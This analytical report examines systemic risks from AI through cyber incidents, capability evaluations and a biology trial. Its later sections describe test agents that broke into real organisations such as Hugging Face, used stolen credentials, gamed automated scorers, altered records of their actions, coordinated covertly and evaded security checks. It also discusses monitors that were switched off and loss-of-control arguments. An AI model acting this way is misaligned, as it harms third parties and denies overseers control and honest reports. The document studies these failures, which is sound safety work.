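- Some systems have far more links than others. A failure that reaches a large cloud provider can spread widely even if the average system passes it to fewer than one other. In finance, according to MBA Newslink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System ‘Pre-Mortem’ Cyber Risk*, researchers estimated that impairing any one of the five most active US banks would affect 38% of the payments network on average.
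- People repair systems and change their behaviour during an emergency.
- The total counts systems, whatever their importance. Five disrupted photo editors matter less than one disrupted power grid.

Nobody knows *R* for AI agents in general, and it would differ for each kind of failure. But connections and response times can affect the outcome as much as the original fault does.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

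The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that accidents are inevitable in some technologies. He developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the theory depends on two properties of a system.

Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unplanned ways that operators can't see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects many others. In the tightly coupled American power grid, for example, a disturbance in Atlanta can show up in measurements in Albany, New York (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2018). In a system with both properties, small faults can combine and escalate before operators understand what is happening.

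Perrow also argued that backup equipment can make a system less safe by adding complexity and encouraging people to take risks. In 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke off and blocked the coolant flow, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build a system of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

The main reply to Perrow's theory came from researchers on high-reliability organisations, who studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that seemed to have very few serious accidents. They attributed this to leaders who valued safety as well as performance, a strong culture of reliability, learning from near misses, and plenty of backup. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019) notes that writers on health care cite this more hopeful theory more often than Perrow's.

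Dulac and colleagues object that the organisations in these studies did not have the properties that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Air traffic control methods had also barely changed in 30 years, and the researchers themselves described the staff as knowing almost everything technical about their work.

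Frontier developers, by contrast, release new systems every few months and can't fully explain how those systems reach their answers. A good safety culture would still help, but air traffic control's record is weak evidence that it would be enough.

Perrow's conclusion is doubtful too. It is hard to test, because a complex system with no accidents may not have had one yet. Dulac and colleagues also point out that the only engineering remedy he considered was backup equipment. Designers can instead remove unnecessary complexity, separate parts that needn't interact, or add interlocks, which physically prevent dangerous combinations of actions. They can also limit the damage without predicting its cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks.

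A hospital can separate its prescribing system from its billing system without understanding the model inside either, which is encouraging for AI. But separating systems gives up some of the speed and convenience that made people connect them, so competing firms may be reluctant to do so.

### NotPetya, 2017

Russian military intelligence released the malicious software NotPetya on 27 June 2017 to cripple Ukrainian infrastructure. *Russia Blamed for 'Costliest Cyberattack in History'* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the American and British governments publicly blamed Russia the following February. NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage both show how a fault in one supplier's software can cause damage around the world, though neither was an AI failure.

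The attackers began with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, trace what happened next:

1. The attackers planted a hidden entrance in M.E.Doc and used it to infect firms across Ukraine, including the local subsidiaries of multinational companies.
2. NotPetya spread through each company's network without human help. It entered computers that lacked a recent security update, collected passwords from their memory, and used those to enter computers that did have the update.
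3. It encrypted the data on each machine and demanded a ransom, but the attackers had not kept track of the decryption codes. Paying could not bring the data back.
4. The companies it paralysed stopped serving their own customers around the world.

The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It lost about $300 million, but its volume fell by only 20%, because staff did the rest of the work by hand. Customers of FedEx's European business still faced delays six weeks later. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million and could not fill some vaccine orders.

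Crosignani and colleagues identified eight large listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia that were hit directly and reported losses totaling about $1.8 billion. They conservatively estimate that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion, about four times as much. The full cost was higher, because these figures leave out Ukrainian firms, government agencies and hospitals.

The economic damage mostly stopped with the direct customers. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on those customers' own customers. Affected firms maintained employment and investment by using their cash reserves and borrowing from banks. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers, which fits the G20's emphasis on substitutability.

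NotPetya met all five conditions in Ukraine, where it hit banks, ministries and electricity firms within hours. Outside Ukraine, it had the capability, the exposure and the means to spread, and companies contained it too late to protect their own networks. But most of the world's trade could continue without the affected firms, so the failure was extremely expensive but not systemic worldwide.

The Ukrainian government helped create the shared dependence by requiring firms to use the compromised software for tax reporting. A regulator could create a similar dependence on AI by making every hospital use the same approved model. The advertising company WPP lost only about $15 million because it had not fully integrated its systems. This supports the case for decoupling, although one company's experience can't settle it.

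### The CrowdStrike outage, 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that monitors computers for attacks. The software has deep access to Windows, so an error in it can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services.

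The error was small. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one part of the software expected 21 inputs, but another supplied only 20. Earlier tests and updates allowed any value for the 21st input, so the program never tried to read it. The new update made the program read that missing input, which crashed Windows.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Over those 78 minutes, an average of about 109,000 machines a minute received it. All the spread came from the shared supplier, and the crashed computers did not infect others, so the branching model doesn't describe this case.

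Withdrawing the update protected machines that came online later, but staff generally had to repair each crashed machine by hand. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

During the CrowdStrike outage, airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some factories and ports closed briefly. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured internet services at 2,232 American hospitals and found disruption at 759, or 34%. The affected services included patient records, scans and monitoring of unborn babies. Most services recovered within 6 hours, but 7.8% were down for more than 48. The study measured services from outside the hospitals, so it couldn't show whether each hospital had found another way to work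 or whether patients came to harm.

These interruptions were short compared with those after a deliberate attack. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* puts the average interruption at more than 24 days when a successful attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures. After an attack, staff also have to find out what the intruder did and make sure it can't happen again, whereas CrowdStrike quickly knew the cause of its failure.

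The outage clearly met four of the conditions: deep access to computers, wide exposure, a shared route for the fault, and late containment, after millions of machines had crashed. Recovery was slow for some organisations but fast enough overall to prevent a lasting breakdown. The outage was a brief systemic failure in the general sense, and would have been much worse if the repair had not worked.

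Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents would do little to contain a failure this fast. Even California's shortest deadline, 24 hours, is far longer than CrowdStrike took to withdraw its update. Reports can help officials prevent later failures, but containing one in progress requires monitoring and the authority to act within minutes. Tully and colleagues knew of no American body that could track the state of hospital technology nationwide in near real time.

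### Updating too slowly or too quickly

Companies hit by NotPetya could have installed a Microsoft security update that blocked one of the main ways it spread. Many firms reportedly delay such updates because they fear disrupting their software. The CrowdStrike outage shows that this fear is reasonable, because the computers that crashed were the ones that installed CrowdStrike's update immediately.

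A staged rollout reduces the second danger. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of the machines it eventually hit and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company already released its main software this way and let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it treated the faulty file as routine data, which it sent to everyone at once. After the outage, it introduced staged releases for these files and hired two outside firms to review its code.

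An AI developer could make a similar mistake by testing each new model carefully but changing its instructions or safety filters for all customers at once. Releasing changes in stages also has a drawback, since the last customers to get a fix stay exposed longer to a flaw that attackers may already be exploiting.

Recovery might be easier with an AI model that runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can restore the previous version for every customer without visiting them on site, which works if that version doesn't have the same flaw. With an open-weight model, each user has to replace their own copy, and some won't. Restoring a model also can't undo what an agent has already done with it, such as sending payments or deleting records that weren't backed up.

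## Could deliberate misuse cause systemic harm?

Deliberate misuse of AI could cause systemic harm, but the evidence has different gaps for cyberattacks and biological attacks. AI agents can already take over a weakly defended computer network by themselves, though nobody has shown one bringing down a well-defended essential service. A biological attack could spread without computers, but it isn't clear how much AI would help anyone prepare one.

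An attacker can also make separate organisations fail together. If 100 hospitals run independent systems that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, ten or more will almost never fail in the same year. But if someone attacks all 100 on one night, with a 10% chance of success at each, there is a 55% chance that ten or more fail at once, even if no two hospitals share a supplier.

### A simulated attack on a company network

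Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated company network to test whether an agent can carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the test, called "The Last Ones". The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

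In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. The table also includes later results from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* and from CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, which tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 with AISI in July.

| Model | Successes in 10 attempts | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 16 |
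| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 | 22 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 | not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | not stated |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 17 |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds once could have a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the average number of steps is a better guide to Kimi K3's ability. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps in CAISI's comparison.

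The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. It has no staff looking for intruders and no defensive software, the agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, and the designers built in a route to full control. A real attacker would also have to get into the network first. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems. But large companies can have weak defences too. Once NotPetya was inside their networks, it spread partly through computers that lacked a security update.

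AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", resembles infrastructure more closely because it includes operational technology, the equipment that controls machinery. The newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Tests on real products also show rapid progress with clear limits. The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra against current software and hardware. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It found several previously unreported flaws, including one in a widely used database program. But it solved none of the hardest challenges and failed against fully hardened targets. It was also hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, which is encouraging because defenders must notice an attack before they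 can contain it.

### How fast the capability is growing

AISI also measures a time horizon for cyber tasks, defined as the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. This is a stricter standard than the 50% used in METR's best-known figures. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster one.

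The tests behind these estimates include only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests no longer show where the model's limit lies. AISI also caps how much text a model can process on each task, to keep results comparable over the years, and an attacker with a larger budget could get more out of the same model. The estimates could also be too high, because AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations, and cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is.

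A model can get better at hacking without being trained to hack. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that these skills increasingly come from general progress in programming and autonomy. A regulator who banned training in cyberattacks would therefore probably not stop models from getting better at them.

### Attackers and defenders

An agent that helps a hospital find and repair a security weakness could also help a criminal exploit it. AISI reports that when its engineers had several frontier models search its own research platform for flaws, every model found something worth fixing. One basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, and it might have missed a criminal's agent as well.

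AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses for defenders: strengthening systems in advance, detecting and investigating threats, and automating the response. British government teams are already exploring these uses. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* warns that tests in artificial environments give a limited understanding of real use, which applies to attack as much as to defence.

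Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how quickly organisations fix flaws, because attackers have the advantage until a flaw is fixed. AI can find a flaw in hours, but somebody still has to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. A web company might manage this in days. A hospital may have to wait for a scanner's manufacturer to supply the fix, and then for a time when no patient needs the scanner. Some old equipment can't accept the fix at all, so its owner has to isolate or replace it.

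It also matters who gets a new model first. In September OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber capability under its own safety framework, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities. Such a restriction can give defenders in that group a head start. But the developer chooses the testers, and is unlikely to include a small clinic.

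### The cryptography discoveries of late 2026

Flaws in cryptography can take a long time to repair. Banks, hospitals and governments rely on a few shared mathematical methods to keep data secret and prove that messages are genuine. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of these methods while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so correcting one company's software won't remove them. Both companies told the US government and have not published the details.

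Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA) had told operators of sensitive military and intelligence systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quotes the agency as saying that the discoveries, alongside quantum computing, present "a significant threat".

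On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography now in use. CNA reports that the White House repeated this on 3 December. The two positions are compatible, because a weakness that nobody can exploit today could still become dangerous while the equipment containing it is in use. Outsiders can't check either claim without the details.

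On 30 November, Anthropic published a separate finding that is easy to confuse with these weaknesses. Its models had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Asianet Newsable's *NSA Accelerates Move to Post Quantum Encryption for Critical Systems* reports that the method is slower than existing ones at the key sizes people use. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* said the NSA's warning concerned a different discovery. OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses they reported don't affect the post-quantum standards, so the advice to adopt those standards still makes sense.

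Following that advice will take years. Some components that check whether a device's software is genuine are difficult or impossible to update after purchase, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. British guidance is for large organisations to have a plan by 2028 and finish by 2035, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. The NSA says adversaries are also copying encrypted data now to read later. Upgrades cannot protect data that has already been copied.

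The concentration of customers among a few large companies may make the switch to post-quantum cryptography easier, because those companies can upgrade many customers at once. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, promised their support in OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*.

These discoveries are evidence of shared exposure, but nobody has reported an attack that exploits the weaknesses. The outcome so far has depended on who found them. Two companies with reputations to protect reported them to the government, which a criminal group would not have done.

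### The biology trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on AI and laboratory work, which had a mostly negative result. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled how a scientist would produce a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

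The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap that small could easily be chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Combining the evidence from all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. This suggests a modest benefit, but it is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing the results.

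The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group to finish the central tasks. Because so few participants finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial's result also may not hold for newer models. Participants with AI used mid-2025 models after four hours of training, and 40% of them never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. Later models may make fewer mistakes, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. But the trial was easier than a real attempt in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials.

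The trial gives a reason to doubt written tests. AISI reports that models answer questions about laboratory problems better than experts with doctorates. Yet both groups in the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner what to do with their hands.

The trial included no trained biologists, so it doesn't show how much a model could help them. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings are consistent with the trial's result, since they concern a newer model and more capable users. But Anthropic set the threshold and decided whether its own model had crossed it.

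### What open-weight release changes

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or improve the filters on every copy, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. The time between the release of a closed model and the release of an equally capable open one therefore gives defenders a chance to prepare.

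Open models are closing the gap with closed models at cyber tasks. The two open models AISI tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at these tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. The Transformation Economy scenario assumes that open models trail closed ones by about 18 months in general.

Kimi K3 roughly fits the newer estimate. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier. CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that its developer, Moonshot AI, later published the weights. Nobody knows yet how soon an open model will match the newer Mythos Preview.

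The lag between closed and open models matters most to organisations that are slow to update their software. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day a closed model appears, and attackers can't find it until they have an equally capable open model. A hospital that takes 12 months to install the fix is exposed for 2 months if open models trail by 10 months, and for 8 months if they trail by 4. Attackers may start sooner by getting around the closed model's safeguards.

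Open models can also be very cheap to run. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. At such prices, an attacker could try hundreds of networks and accept that most attempts would fail. In the Open Frontier scenario, states and criminals automate attacks in much this way.

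In biology, developers may have a safeguard that still works after they publish a model's weights. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained this way kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge. In October 2026 AISI tested the same approach on open-weight protein models and found that it worked, but that further training could sometimes undo it. Filtering therefore looks useful, but developers shouldn't rely on it alone when deciding whether to publish a dangerous model.

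### The five conditions in each field

| Condition | Cyber operations | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to do serious damage | Shown against weakly defended systems, but not against fully hardened ones | Not shown for novices. Anthropic reports significant help for well-resourced groups |
| Wide exposure | Met, through shared software and cryptography | Met if few people are immune to the pathogen |
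| A way to spread | Met, as NotPetya showed without AI | Depends on the pathogen |
| Late containment | Not shown for an AI-run attack on an essential service | Depends on how soon health authorities notice the outbreak |
| Slow recovery | Met for single hospitals after an attack, but not shown for a whole country's services | Likely in a large epidemic |

In cyber operations, the main doubt is whether AI-run attacks would overwhelm the people who contain and repair the damage. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations, which would test part of this. In biology, the main doubt is whether AI would enable people to carry out an attack they otherwise could not. The most useful next test would be a larger trial with current models that includes some participants with laboratory training.

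## Could AI agents acting outside their instructions cause systemic harm?

AI agents could cause systemic harm that nobody intended, but there is no known case of it yet. In 2026, during security tests, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into at least four real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The agents had the skill to do serious damage, but they didn't control any service that society relies on, and most were only trying to pass a test.

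### How an agent can do harm nobody asked for

Developers train agents by rewarding results they can measure, which may differ from the results they want. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. Researchers call this reward hacking. Similarly, an agent that looks after a hospital's computers might switch off the alarms that create fault reports if its training rewarded it for having few open reports.

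An agent can also use access it has for one job to do something else. If it was trained to keep trying until it succeeds, it may use a password it finds, whereas an employee who finds a colleague's password usually knows not to use it, even if no rule mentions that password.

Copies of a model also tend to behave alike, so hospitals that share an agent could all lose their alarms in the same week.

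Running many copies also makes rare behaviour likely to appear somewhere. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reports that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model broke into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one break-in during *n* runs would be

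1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^*n*

This gives a 35% chance for 10,000 runs and 99% for 100,000. The true chances are probably lower because the runs were not really independent. Four of the six break-ins came from the same test scenario.

### Errors, cheating and a lasting aim to resist control

Unwanted behaviour can have at least three explanations, and each needs different evidence.

An error comes from a false belief, for example that a real company is part of a simulation. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, so investigators can look for the belief there. This reasoning is useful evidence but may leave out part of what drives the model. If the agent acted in error, it should also stop once it learns the truth.

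An agent cheats when it recognises a limit and breaks it to get a better score. To show that an agent cheated, investigators need signs that it understood the limit and that its behaviour depends on the score. If they give it a task it can solve honestly, most of the cheating should stop.

A lasting aim to resist control would be the most dangerous of the three, because the agent would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. A single break-in can't establish such an aim, so investigators would need to see the same model hide from people, disable oversight or protect itself across unrelated tasks, including tasks where this didn't improve its score. Finding no such evidence is only partly reassuring, since an agent with this aim would try not to leave any.

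### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym. The test asks an agent to attack a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI had reduced its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do.

Some of the tasks were impossible. According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

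The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

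According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own commands on 41 servers, gained administrator-level control of a group of machines and downloaded four private collections of code.

Early accounts said the agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR found a slightly different motive. Many agents had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they thought an automated scorer would also check how they had got them, so they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and 97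 gave information about the scorer or access to it as one of their reasons. OpenAI had not set up this check, so the agents that already had flags could have passed by submitting them.

The agents often recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

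This is strong evidence of cheating, but some agents did more than seek a score for themselves. They gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the group, or gathered passwords because somebody might find them useful. OpenAI reports that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks.

The evidence that agents have a lasting aim to resist control is much weaker. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% managed it in small tests. The reasons they wrote down were about the automated scorer. Agents also tried to get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

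METR's conclusions have limits. Its team of three spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could redact the report. METR says the report explains any redactions that were important to its conclusions. The team had no mandate to examine how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. It had too much text to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse most of it. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

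### Eight weeks of warnings

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the attack. The agents were inside for about two and a half days before Hugging Face shut them out.

OpenAI had received several earlier warnings, which its technical report and its public account describe:

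- In late May, an internal team saw an agent use an improvised message board and saw agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using such a board. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.
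- On 19 July, another alert finally led to a wider investigation. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, nine days after they had broken in.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors were not running on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well against an unfamiliar one.

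### The breaches Anthropic found

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three more cases. In each, a model was trying to find a flag on a fictional company's network. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, it did. The three models responded differently when they reached real systems:

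- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on every time.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. The model had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, before the library's automatic security removed it. The model also stole a security company's login details and used them to go further.
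- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped by itself.

Anthropic considers these cases closer to operational failures than to failures in the models' training. That description fits the research model fairly well, because it stopped once it had corrected its false belief. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because in two of its four runs the model concluded that the real company was part of the exercise, which may have been a genuine mistake or a rationalization.

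The earliest case dates from April, and Anthropic began its review on 23 July. The two organisations it had contacted by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic could find the breaches because it had kept the records, but nobody had been watching them at the time.

METR cites an incident report from AISI as evidence that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards.

### Why none of the cases became systemic

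| Condition | Hugging Face intrusion | Mythos 5's software package | Anthropic's other two breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to do serious damage | Met for one company's systems | Partly met, through code run on 15 systems and stolen login details | Partly met, against weak defences |
| Wide exposure | Possible, because many people use the site | Possible, because anyone could install the package | Not met |
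| A way to spread | Available, but the agents didn't use it to reach the public | Met, through the public library | Not shown |
| Late containment | Met for Hugging Face, but not for its users | Partly met, since removal took an hour but the theft went unnoticed | Met |
| Slow recovery | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Limited access best explains why the harm was small. The agents reached databases, code and research machines, but could not stop payments or close a hospital. The most worrying possibility was that they would alter something Hugging Face distributes, much as attackers had used a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and its published software was clean. Inside OpenAI, agents did replace a trusted software component with their own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other system ran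 it.

Detection also helped, though the developers didn't do most of it. Hugging Face's staff and the software library's automatic checks stopped the two cases with the clearest potential to spread.

People had little chance to refuse, because the agents didn't ask them for permission. Some agents held back themselves. One had credentials that could delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but decided not to use them that way, and others read the message board and declined to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. METR found that ethical concerns seldom limited what agents did.

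There was also some luck. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents suddenly stopped running, including all 11 that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process ended them, but doesn't know which one. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. It was also lucky that the agents were seeking something as narrow as information about a test, and that some gave up when they didn't find it.

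### Useful warnings or products of the tests?

OpenAI calls the intrusion a "warning shot". On this reading, the cases are useful because they exposed specific failures that rules could address before something worse happened. Monitors were off during dangerous tests, staff who saw early signs did not get a run stopped, and outsiders learned of the problem only after a break-in. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies.

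A sceptic can argue that the tests produced the behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic told models to attack computers, removed safeguards and, in many cases, set tasks that the models couldn't complete as instructed. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that agents running with ChatGPT's instructions and software could be over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its agents did.

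The sceptic is probably right that ordinary customers would see much less of this behaviour. But if agents did 100 times as much work in ordinary use as in tests, a rate 100 times lower would produce the same number of incidents.

The behaviour also began outside hacking tests. In May, an agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through OpenAI's internet restrictions because it couldn't open some linked files. A few days later, another left a note asking other agents for a missing scientific file. OpenAI had not meant to make either task impossible, and files often go missing in ordinary workplaces.

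Developers also use their newest models internally before release, so weak internal safeguards are a risk even if the public versions are safe. OpenAI has since begun to require chain-of-thought monitoring in this kind of training and testing, and both companies paused some of their work. The cases are good evidence of what agents can do and of how developers failed to respond, but poor evidence of how often an agent in a hospital or bank would do the same.

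### What would have to change

Agents that cheat for a score could cause systemic harm even without a lasting aim, if organisations gave them enough access. Suppose many hospitals let copies of one agent manage their computers, including the backups. If one copy found a harmful shortcut and could share it with the others, the hospitals might lose the same service within hours. At Hugging Face, hundreds of agents switched to the attack the day one of them shared a working method.

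A hospital can guard against each part of that example by keeping backups where the agent can't reach them, requiring a person to approve dangerous changes, and stopping its agents from communicating with those elsewhere. The danger grows if competition or cost leads many organisations to remove these barriers at the same time.

Loss of control would go further, because people could no longer correct or shut down the AI systems. The main argument that this could happen assumes that AI comes to do most AI research, which it did not yet do at Anthropic in October 2026. It has three steps:

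1. AI systems would design the training, tests and monitors for their successors, so a flaw in one generation could pass to the next. Training has already strengthened bad habits on a smaller scale. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.
2. Access, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent may seek them whatever it wants in the end. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Of the 100 agents METR examined, 66 showed a broad interest in shared infrastructure or credentials.
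3. People would need AI to check work that was too fast or too extensive for them to read, and the checker might share the flaw. METR already had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing.

Together these steps lead to something like the Take-Off scenario.

The main objection is that the second step goes well beyond the evidence. The agents in July sought access for a few days to solve a particular problem, and they recorded what they were doing. They interfered with one another's work. Some agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to survive. Developers can also train agents to stop when a task is impossible, and people still control the computers. After the intrusion, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights.

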